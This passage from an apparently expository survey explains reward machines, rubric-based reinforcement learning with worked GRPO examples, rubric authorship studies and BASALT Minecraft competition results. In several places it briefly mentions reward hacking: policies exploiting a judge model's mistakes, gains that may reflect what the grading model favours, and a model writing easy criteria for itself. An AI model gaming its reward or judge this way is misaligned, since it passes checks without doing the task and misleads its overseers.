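### Does every new task need new structure?

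The main objection to the hybrid approach is that people have to write new structure for each task. KAIROS used the same classifier for all four Minecraft tasks, but each task had its own sequence of steps, and building a bridge would have needed another. Shah and colleagues had hoped that the competition would encourage "general-purpose techniques rather than task-specific hard-coding". Obsidian, the runner-up in 2021, came closer to that goal. It trained agents for all four tasks with the same imitation learning algorithm and changed little between tasks except the available items, the training time and a few settings. In 2022, KAIROS dropped its state machine and learned from demonstrations and preference comparisons instead. It finished far behind GoUp but won a research prize.

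How much this matters depends on how often the task recurs. A factory can reasonably spend weeks programming a job that a robot will repeat a million times, but nobody could write the structure by hand for an assistant that receives a different request every few minutes.

Models can now write the task structure. Besides RM-VLM, *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) shows this with GPT-4o, which wrote both reward machines and the code for detecting events. One task was to mine a diamond in a 3D world similar to Minecraft, where the agent first needs wood, stone and iron. An agent trained with GPT-4o's reward machine consistently completed the whole sequence, while one rewarded only for the diamond made little progress. In a separate test on 1,000 smaller tasks, larger models wrote correct reward machines more reliably. Neither GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, nor the 31-billion-parameter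 model in RM-VLM was among the most capable models in late 2026, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

People can also read a reward machine before anyone trains on it, which isn't possible with a reward model learned from comparisons. A user could look at the three rows for the animal pen and notice that none of them includes a house. Creus Castanver and colleagues make this check optional because someone needs to have time to do it. A program can catch some errors without a person's help. The six failures in RM-VLM's writing test, for example, were malformed machines, for instance with two arrows that applied at once.

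The reply therefore answers much of the objection about labour, but these experiments still took considerable human work. Parac and Ardon wrote a description of each environment and, for the language model, a list of its physical rules, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened. They also gave the vision model example images for most events and used some correctly labelled recordings to measure its error rates. Much of this work can be reused for every task in the same environment, so it is less of a burden than writing each task's structure by hand, but people would have to repeat it for a new environment.

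Their tasks were also unusually well suited to the method. Most of the instructions already listed the steps or conditions, and each step ended in something either true or false. A language model could easily write "the waterfall is beautiful" on the last arrow of a reward machine, but the vision model, which struggled to recognise an open window in these experiments, would then have to recognise a beautiful waterfall.

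## Turning a description into a list of marked criteria

Reward machines suit tasks in which each step ends in a condition that is either true or false. Most requests to a chatbot have no such steps. When a patient asks for an explanation of a hospital note, for example, the answer arrives all at once, and it can be accurate and clear but incomplete. People can still break the question "is this a good answer?" into smaller yes-or-no questions, or criteria. A rubric is a list of these criteria, each with a weight.

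Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. Training on rubrics is a hybrid method in which a person or a model writes criteria for a request, a judge model marks answers against them, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high marks more likely. As with a reward machine, people can read the criteria and object to them before training starts.

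### Scoring an answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at explaining hospital notes to patients. For one particular note, the developer writes four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains the diagnosis in everyday words | 5 |
| Explains what the new tablets are for | 3 |
| Lists the symptoms that need urgent help | 2 |
| Gives the wrong dose for the tablets | −4 |

The weights settle something the request leaves open, which is how much each quality matters compared with the others. A negative weight marks something the answer shouldn't contain. A judge model reads the request and an answer, then marks each criterion as true of the answer or not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks into a reward like this:

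$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion true of the answer and 0 if not. The first sum gives points for good qualities the answer has, and the second gives points for errors it avoids. Dividing by the total of the absolute weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In the example this total is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14.

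| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first two criteria, correct dose | 5 + 3 + 4 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |
| Meets all three, wrong dose | 5 + 3 + 2 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |
| Empty | 4 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 |

An empty answer scores 4/14 because it doesn't give a wrong dose. An answer that gives the wrong dose and otherwise only explains what the tablets are for scores 3/14, which is lower than the empty answer.

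Working through such cases before training may reveal rankings the developer didn't expect. An answer that explains only the diagnosis and makes no error scores 9/14. The complete answer with the wrong dose scores higher, and the developer would have to raise the penalty above 5 to reverse this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem that, in a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by labelling some criteria as essential and giving zero reward to any answer that fails one of them.

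### From marks to a better policy

Most work on rubrics updates the policy with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each request, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. Each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

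$A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. If the three answers in the table formed a group, their advantages would be about 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. The update makes every word of the first two answers more likely and every word of the empty answer less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

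GRPO therefore rewards the answer with the wrong dose, because its score is above the group's average. That answer would get a negative advantage only once the model's other answers had improved. GRPO also receives a single number per answer, which doesn't show which criterion the answer failed. The model can learn that wrong doses are bad only through comparisons of many answers with and without them.

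If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. This is common when the reward is pass or fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request on which each answer has a 10 percent chance of passing. With eight answers per group, all eight fail 43 percent of the time. A rubric usually separates answers that a pass-or-fail check would treat as equal failures, but ties still occur. In the hospital rubric, an answer that meets only the first criterion scores 9/14, and so does one that meets only the second and third.

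Some researchers instead add up the weights of all the criteria that are true of the answer, including the negative ones, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. The three answers in the table then score 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which seems more natural for the empty one. But GRPO would produce the same advantages with either formula, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group doesn't change them, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves. The choice matters only if the developer also raises negative totals to zero, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does. An answer containing only the wrong dose would then tie with an empty one, and the model couldn't learn that the answer with the wrong dose is worse.

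### What "Rubrics as Rewards" found

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on two sets of about 20,000 questions each, one medical and one scientific. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric covers the reasoning, which an answer key containing only the number 150 would miss. It gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose should be partial. It takes off a point if the answer leaves out the risk of overcorrection.

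The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared three ways of using criteria:

- In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted average. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9.
- In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.
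- In the predefined version, the judge marks every answer against the same four general criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

They also trained models on two rewards without rubrics. In one, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the other, it compared each answer with the reference answer before rating it.

The implicit version did best overall. It improved results over simple ratings by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31 percent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The implicit version also had a small but consistent advantage over comparison with a reference answer. The predefined criteria did poorly because they missed what each question required.

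The 31 percent figure probably overstates the benefit to patients. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so the model may have learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly as well as how to give better medical answers. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because its questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

The exact weights seem to matter less than the range of criteria. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with full rubrics scored 37.2 percent. Removing the importance labels gave a score of 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

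### Verifiable rewards as rubrics with one criterion

Suppose a rubric's only criterion, with a weight of 1, is that the final answer matches a known one. The formula then gives 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is the same as a verifiable reward.

Treating the two as one method is useful because many tasks are partly checkable. In the hospital example, a program could compare the dose in the answer with the dose in the note, but only a person or a judge model could decide whether the answer uses everyday words. Yu and colleagues built a system that grades answers to questions about images, handling each criterion separately. If a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model is not given the correct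 value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the answer. A judge model assesses all other criteria.

Across three training datasets, training with this system gave average scores on 15 benchmarks that were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on verifiable rewards alone. The gain is modest, but most of those benchmarks score only the final answer, so they could detect little improvement in anything else.

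The formulas are equivalent, but the marks are not equally trustworthy, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious choice to write criteria for specialised work. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, uses expert-written rubrics with weights from −10 to 10. But expert rubrics take a lot of labour. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues trained a model on 1,864 science and mathematics questions whose rubrics contained 33,554 criteria, or 18 per question. When they replaced human-written rubrics with ones written by a language model, the results were worse on seven of nine measures.

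A model can do better if it has a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, where they could compare its rubrics with those of physicians. They trained the same small model in six ways and scored it on 1,000 conversations that they had kept out of training:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Simple ratings from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
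| Ratings by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics from physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two are too close to rank, so a model with a reference answer seems to write rubrics about as useful as a physician's. This reduces the experts' work, since they need to write only one good answer per question, and many datasets already contain one. But someone must still know what a good answer looks like, and a new request may not have one yet.

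Without a reference answer, models often choose the wrong criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and had experts write rubrics from the request alone. Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred answer 58.0 percent of the time with its own rubrics, little better than chance, and 85.3 percent of the time with the experts' rubrics. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models tested, and having a model write more rubrics or revise them did little to close it.

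One of the requests was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The experts' rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate. The model treated the missing rate as part of the calculation and wrote a rubric that checked whether the arithmetic was right, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 percent and calculated a total.

The researchers chose hard cases, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, which may be why rubrics written without a reference answer did only about three points worse than physicians' rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' work. In medicine, however, models capture the broad intent of human rubrics but miss their fine clinical detail, according to *RubricRAG* (2026). Showing the models rubrics for similar questions helps.

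Automatic methods for writing rubrics are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates a set of example answers, add missing requirements and remove shallow ones. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9 percent more closely than the best competing method's did. A model trained on the rubrics also did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench than one trained with the strongest alternative. Both comparisons are with other automatic methods, so they don't show how close the rubrics come to expert ones.

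### Adding criteria during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover everything a model will do once training changes it. Rezaei and colleagues describe a rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, which gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

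Their method has a language model compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turn differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, about eight per question. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, this raised the win rate from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent, so much of the original gain may come from longer answers.

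Another reason to change a rubric is that its difficulty should suit the model. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that early in training a strict rubric may give every answer a similarly low score, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. It therefore trains a second model to write criteria that become more demanding as the policy improves. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project, trains one model to write both the answers and the criteria. That model could make its job easier by writing criteria it already meets, so a fixed copy of the original model screens the criteria and a separate, fixed judge scores the answers.

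### Vague requests lead to vague rubrics

Better rubric writers can't fully solve the problem if the request is too open-ended. "Explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any list of criteria to cover, so the writer falls back on criteria like "is clear and accurate", which judges apply inconsistently. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly from Amazon, therefore rewrites the requests as well as the rubrics.

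Making a request more specific can backfire. In one example, a model took the request "how much testosterone level are safe in mens" and narrowed it to a question about the normal upper limit in the "Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline". It then wrote six criteria about what that guideline says. Four answers from the model being trained all failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no difference in scores to learn from.

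Their own method first has several strong models answer the original request and extracts the main points from the answers. It then builds a scenario in which one or two of those points are the core of the right answer. In the testosterone example, a sports medicine consultant sees that an Olympic powerlifter's morning level is 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. The new criteria included ruling out natural causes and considering outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria were true of some answers and false of others.

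The scenario also lets the writer put the necessary knowledge into the criteria. A judge marking "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" only has to look for that explanation, whereas a judge marking "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" has to know it already. The researchers found that different judge models agreed more often on the first kind, although they had only 59 examples of the second. A vague criterion can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In a case from *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric required a definition of convergence without specifying what the term means, and an answer that described it wrongly got full marks.

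On ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests, the model scored 71.0 before this training and 76.5 after it. Rubric training on the original requests lowered the score to 68.6, and training on requests that were only reworded lowered it to 67.1. Training on requests rewritten as scenarios, but without the extracted points, raised it to 73.6. These results support the claim that vague requests make rubric training less effective, at least for this model.

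However, rewriting changes the task. The person who asked about safe testosterone levels was probably not treating an Olympic powerlifter, and a good answer for the consultant might be useless to that person. This doesn't matter much to a developer who can choose the training requests, since the ArenaHard results show that the model also got better at requests nobody had rewritten. It matters more to someone who wants a score for one particular vague request, because they would have to make it more specific themselves or accept a rubric that reflects the rubric writer's guesses.

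### Reusing a small amount of expert judgement

When a system does the same job many times, experts can settle the criteria once. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, did this for a model that rewrites people's questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping important names and numbers (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being cleanly written (0.15). Before training, they checked that a judge model using these criteria ranked rewrites the same way the experts had.

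The same four criteria apply to every question, like the general criteria that did poorly in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The four criteria work better here, probably because every request involves the same narrow job.

The researchers combined the judge's score with an automatic measure of how well the search went, then compared several rewards. The success rate is the share of questions for which one of the top three search results contained the answer:

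| Reward | Groups with a usable signal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.91% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Detailed automatic measure | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Detailed automatic measure and expert criteria | 44.6% | 74.00% |

With the pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5 percent of groups contained answers with different rewards, and the trained model did worse than using the original questions. The detailed automatic measure produced enough differences in reward to learn from, but only matched the result without rewriting. Adding the experts' criteria barely increased the number of groups with different rewards, yet it produced the only clear improvement. The criteria evidently helped more by making the rewards favor better rewrites than by giving the algorithm extra differences to learn from.

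The gain over no rewriting is only about two points. Bansal and colleagues also had financial documents in mind, where only an expert can judge whether a result is good, but they ran the experiment on Natural Questions, a public dataset with known answers. The automatic measure depended on those answers, which a company searching its own documents would usually not have.

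## Which approach did best on Minecraft tasks described only in words

Researchers have mostly tested reward functions, human comparisons, judge models and rubrics on different tasks, with different measures of success, so it is hard to tell which works best. The BASALT competition offers a more direct comparison. In 2021 and 2022, teams with very different methods built agents for the same four Minecraft tasks, and people judged the results. Researchers have since used these tasks to test newer methods.

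### How the competition compared agents

Shah and colleagues gave entrants the descriptions, the reward-free worlds and recordings of people doing each task. Otherwise they took what they call a "no-holds-barred" approach, letting teams write scripts, collect more human feedback or use any learning algorithm, because people building AI systems in the real world can use any method. The ban on reading the game's internal data applied during training too, so a team couldn't, for example, look up whether its agent was in a village and reward it for being there.

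This rule made hand-written rewards much harder to use, since they would have had to be computed from little more than the screen image. None of the entries whose methods the organisers describe trained an agent on such a reward. The competition therefore can't show how well hand-written rewards would work where more information is available, such as in a factory whose sensors report where every part is.

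In each comparison, a judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task from the same starting point in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. Milani and colleagues explain that scoring agents individually would be hard because many complete only part of a task. Judges could overlook something the organisers cared about, but Shah and colleagues didn't see this as a major problem for the competition, since entrants should aim for whatever the judges will prefer. They add that in a real application, someone would have to make sure that the judges' preferences reflect real value.

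A rating system called TrueSkill turned the judges' choices into scores. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. An agent gains more by beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one, and new agents' ratings change faster because they are less certain. The organisers chose the pairs of agents whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most.

To combine the four tasks, Shah and colleagues converted each rating as follows and then took the average:

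$$\text{score} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all agents' ratings on it. If the ratings on one task have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, an agent rated 24 scores 2. On another task, every agent fails in much the same way and the standard deviation is only 0.1, so an agent 0.2 above the mean scores 0.2. Without the minimum of 1 in the formula, that agent would also score 2, and a negligible difference could decide the competition.

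### Three entries finished close together in 2021

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. These are the scores of the top three and of the organisers' starter agent, which they had trained by behaviour cloning:

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
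| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Starter agent | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS's hybrid agent won entirely because of its score on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was −0.05, compared with 0.74 for Obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. No entry made much progress on the village house task, where all scores were between −0.12 and 0.18.

Obsidian learned only from demonstrations. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, assuming that the people in the recordings chose well. This estimate implies both a reward function and a policy, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn them separately. The team also gave its agent a network with memory. Shah and colleagues report that memory helped the agent swim, which requires repeating an action for a long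 time. In the waterfall task, it helped the agent stay nearby and end the attempt after pouring the water, when an agent without memory might have wandered off.

NotYourRL had planned to learn from preference comparisons as well as recordings. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it labelled pairs of clips automatically using three rules:

- A clip of a person beats a clip of the agent.
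- A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A clip from late in an attempt beats one from earlier.

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. But training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone.

The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A model could probably recognise a person by smooth camera movements without knowing what a pen is. High accuracy on such labels is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned the goal. The result also does not count against learning from people's preferences, because no person had expressed any. The top teams entered one hybrid agent and two that learned by imitation. Shah and colleagues note that none of these teams used human feedback during training,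 although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it.

The top three agents in 2021 scored too close together to rank reliably. Judges declared a draw in 80 percent of comparisons, and only 0.12 points separated first place from third. The uncertainty in an agent's rating on a single task was typically about 0.7, so the uncertainty in its average score across the four tasks could be as large as 0.35 if the errors were independent. Shah and colleagues accept that repeating the evaluation might change the order of the top three, but fourth place was half a point behind third.

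### A scripted hybrid won clearly in 2022

The organisers kept the same four tasks in 2022 but let every team start from VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model. They also added two human players and an agent that acted at random. Milani and colleagues report these scores:

| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
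| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Starter agent | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's scripted hybrid won on every task except the cave. Its lead was largest on the waterfall and the house, where it relied heavily on its scripts. It still scored 1.44 points below the weaker of the two human players, but both were among the researchers who later published the competition's data, so they knew the tasks unusually well. GoUp's 0.73 can't be compared with KAIROS's 0.67 from the year before, because the scores come from different groups of players.

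UniTeam won the cave task with a form of imitation that searches the recordings while the agent plays. It used VPT to convert the agent's recent view into a list of numbers, found the most similar moment in the recordings, and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds of play). This works well for exploring, where many recorded moments look alike and a small error does little harm. UniTeam did little better than average on the building tasks.

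The third-placed team, voggite, improved on the starter agent by giving rare actions more weight in training. It also hand-coded a little structure. For example, when the agent poured its water, the team's code made it start climbing down the mountain to take the picture. The agent came second among the entries on the waterfall task.

Two teams tried to train agents from human preferences in 2022, and both scored slightly below the starter agent. KAIROS replaced its earlier state machine with this approach. KABasalt, which scored −0.38, planned a similar approach but had to do a lot of work to make VPT compatible with existing training software.

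These results are weak evidence against preference learning because the rules allowed only ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. The competition's own judges took about five minutes per comparison, and at that pace ten hours yields fewer than 120 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 900 to teach a simulated robot a single backflip. Shorter clips would have allowed more comparisons, but people can't judge from a short clip whether a finished house suits its village.

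Judges were also more decisive in 2022, calling draws in 27 to 44 percent of comparisons, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues caution that the difference may come from a change of judges. A small group of contractors judged the agents in 2021, while in 2022 the organisers recruited 65 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The workers had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify every choice in at least 100 characters, and the organisers discarded 417 poor answers. Including human players and a random agent probably also made some pairs easier to separate. The drop in draws therefore doesn't measure how much the agents improved, but it makes the 2022 ranking more informative.

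### Learning from video without recorded key presses

In 2023, Milani and colleagues released the competition's data so that others could test new agents on the same tasks. The dataset contains 361 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks and all the judgements from 2022, which cover 17 players. The team asks researchers to use 11 specified test worlds per task, to let agents see only the screen, and to have people do the final evaluation.

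In October 2026, Ryu, Chen and colleagues used these worlds to test an agent called Mirror (*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*). Mirror combines two models. A video planner takes recent play and generates a video of the next 1.6 seconds as a skilled player might see them. A much smaller video-to-action model works out which keys and mouse movements would produce what the video shows.

The planner began as a general video model from NVIDIA. Ryu and colleagues trained it on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft recordings, and then separately for each task on the competition's recordings. It learned only from the pictures. The video-to-action model, meanwhile, started out knowing nothing about the controls and learned them by playing:

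1. The planner generates a video of what should happen next.
2. The video-to-action model guesses which keys to press, and the system adds some random variation.
3. The agent presses those keys, and the game shows what actually happens.
4. The video-to-action model trains to predict the keys it pressed from the pictures before and after.

The last step produces a correct example even when the agent fails to follow the plan. If the plan shows water pouring from the bucket but the agent jumps instead, the model still learns what jumping looks like. The planner then makes a new plan from the current picture, and that plan will probably still show water pouring. Eventually the agent presses the right button through random variation, the water flows, and the model learns how to pour. An agent that only played at random would seldom learn the later steps of a task, because it would have to reach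 them by luck. Mirror needed five hours of game time per task.

This training didn't use the task description. The planner learned from recordings made by people who had read it. Mirror therefore learns from demonstrations, and its main advantage is that it doesn't need a record of which keys people pressed. Recordings without keypresses are much more plentiful, since most gameplay videos on the internet show only the screen.

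Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with the recorded attempts of earlier BASALT agents and with four Minecraft models that follow instructions. The "KAIROS" in their results is the team's 2022 entry, not the hybrid that won in 2021. These are the success rates:

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | Village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded key presses | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
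| Mirror, with recorded key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT with behaviour cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of four instruction-following models | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

With 11 worlds per task, 82 percent means nine successes and 36 percent means four. Mirror therefore beat UniTeam in the cave task by two worlds and tied with GoUp's scripts in the waterfall task. Four successes in 11 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 69 percent. A score of zero also doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task, because an agent that could build a pen one time in five would still fail in all 11 worlds about 9 percent of the time.

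The waterfall result is still impressive, since none of the other learned agents in the comparison succeeded even once. Ryu and colleagues found that the imitators tended to drift into situations unlike any in the recordings. GoUp's script could pour the water, but the agent sometimes froze once it was underwater, whereas Mirror had learned from human players how to get out. Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to succeed at the waterfall task through learned behaviour alone. They may be overlooking Obsidian's 2021 agent, which they didn't test. It also learned by imitation and, according to the organisers' description, sometimes poured its waterfall and ended the attempt beside it.

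Mirror also used much more computing power. Training its planner on Minecraft took about 4,700 hours on H200 processors, while the organisers of the 2022 competition retrained each finalist's agents for at most four days on a single, much older processor. The entrants did have VPT, which OpenAI had trained on tens of thousands of hours of video. Even so, Mirror's lead over the 2022 imitators could come as much from four years of progress in video models as from its method of learning the controls.

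### Why the pen and the house remain difficult

A shortage of recordings can't fully explain why every learned agent failed at the pen and house tasks. The dataset has 89 hours of people building pens and 85 hours of people building houses, compared with 97 hours for waterfalls. Task length doesn't fully explain it either, since people took an average of 119 seconds to build a pen, only 35 seconds longer than the 84 they took for a waterfall.

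The number of things that have to go right may matter more. Making a waterfall takes one bucket of water in the right place. For the animal pen, the 2022 judges had to check six requirements, including that animals couldn't escape, and a single missing fence post could spoil all the work that followed.

GoUp's scripts built the house in 10 of 11 worlds, the best evidence from BASALT for writing structure by hand, but the team completed the animal pen in only two. A fixed sequence of actions can do much of the building because a house stays where the agent puts it, whereas an agent penning animals has to respond as they move. The hybrid approach therefore did best where people could write down most of the procedure in advance. Scripts for building houses don't help with a new task, though, and Milani and colleagues warn that agents tuned to BASALT's four tasks could give a false impression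 of progress.

### Counting successes without human judges

For fairness, Ryu and colleagues departed from the dataset's guidelines and replaced the human judges with what they call objective criteria. An attempt at the cave task succeeds if the agent enters a cave or ravine. An attempt at the waterfall task succeeds if the agent pours the water and the last frame shows the waterfall. If Mirror ran out of time, the last frame counted as its picture.

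Unlike a TrueSkill score, a success rate means the same thing whichever agents are in the comparison. It also shows how far an agent is from finishing a task, which a judge's choice between two failures can't show.

Ryu and colleagues' criteria don't test for beauty, although the version of the task they print asks for a "beautiful" waterfall, an "aesthetic" picture and a "nice" view. They underline these words to show how hard the task is to specify. An agent could meet the criteria by pouring water over a muddy ledge and facing it at the end. The criteria closely match the two yes-or-no questions that judges answered in 2022, but leave out the questions about the location and the picture, on which GoUp's agent did badly. Ryu and colleagues say that Mirror's waterfalls look varied and similar to ones people make. They may well be right, since the planner learned from waterfalls made by people,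 but nobody has asked judges to compare them.

The choice of measure matters for the house task. GoUp's success rate of 91 percent is close to the human players' 100 percent, but the judges in 2022 placed its houses roughly midway between the starter agent's and people's. One judge, comparing two players on this task, commented that the better one had built a house but used the wrong type of block. Ryu and colleagues define success for the cave and the waterfall but not for the house, so it isn't clear whether a house like that would count.

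### Testing written rewards and written instructions

BASALT provides little evidence about written rewards, but Ryu and colleagues also tested Mirror on a Minecraft task that has an obvious reward. The agent starts with nothing and must progress from wood through stone and iron to a diamond. Dreamer V3, a reinforcement learning system from other researchers, receives a reward for each new item. After about 10 million steps of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 1.7 percent of attempts. Mirror, which received no rewards, did so in 8.6 percent under the same time limit, even though Dreamer V3 had simplified crafting and faster mining.

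This doesn't show that demonstrations are better than rewards. Dreamer V3 had no recordings to learn from, and with about ten times as much practice it does find diamonds, which Mirror's self-taught version has not yet done. Mirror was also a hybrid on its longest task. Its planner can't handle a task that takes an hour, so Ryu and colleagues hand-wrote a program that checks the agent's inventory and selects which of 16 subgoals the planner should pursue next.

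Having a model interpret the task description has been tested only to a limited extent. The four instruction-following models in the BASALT comparison found caves in 36 to 45 percent of attempts and failed at every other task. Ryu and colleagues report that the models struggled to follow the task descriptions. The newest of these models date from 2025 and are specialised for Minecraft, so their failures are weak evidence of how the strongest general models of late 2026 would do with the same text.

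Mirror did better with short commands. In a separate experiment, Ryu and colleagues gave the planner only a written instruction, such as "chop down the tree", with no recordings of that task. The agent had 30 seconds to carry it out in a new world. Across ten tasks it succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a cloned policy given the same kind of instruction. It was very reliable at digging and climbing hills, but it entered a cave in only half of its attempts and never managed to light one with torches. These instructions are much less ambiguous than "in the style of the village", because an observer can easily tell whether the agent has chopped down the tree.

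## Whether a description contains enough information

An agent needs little information beyond the command itself to "chop down the tree". It has to look at the village to build a house "in the style of the village", and it may have to find out which team is meant to "send the report to the team". Researchers disagree about how much of this missing information an AI system can supply for itself.

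One view is that a short description should be enough for a capable agent, as it is for a capable colleague, because context and common sense fill most of the gaps. An agent can look around for clues, and a language model has usually read enough to know what people mean by a request. The opposing view is that no description covers every case, however long it is, and that colleagues manage with short ones only because they can also rely on laws, customs and the chance to ask.

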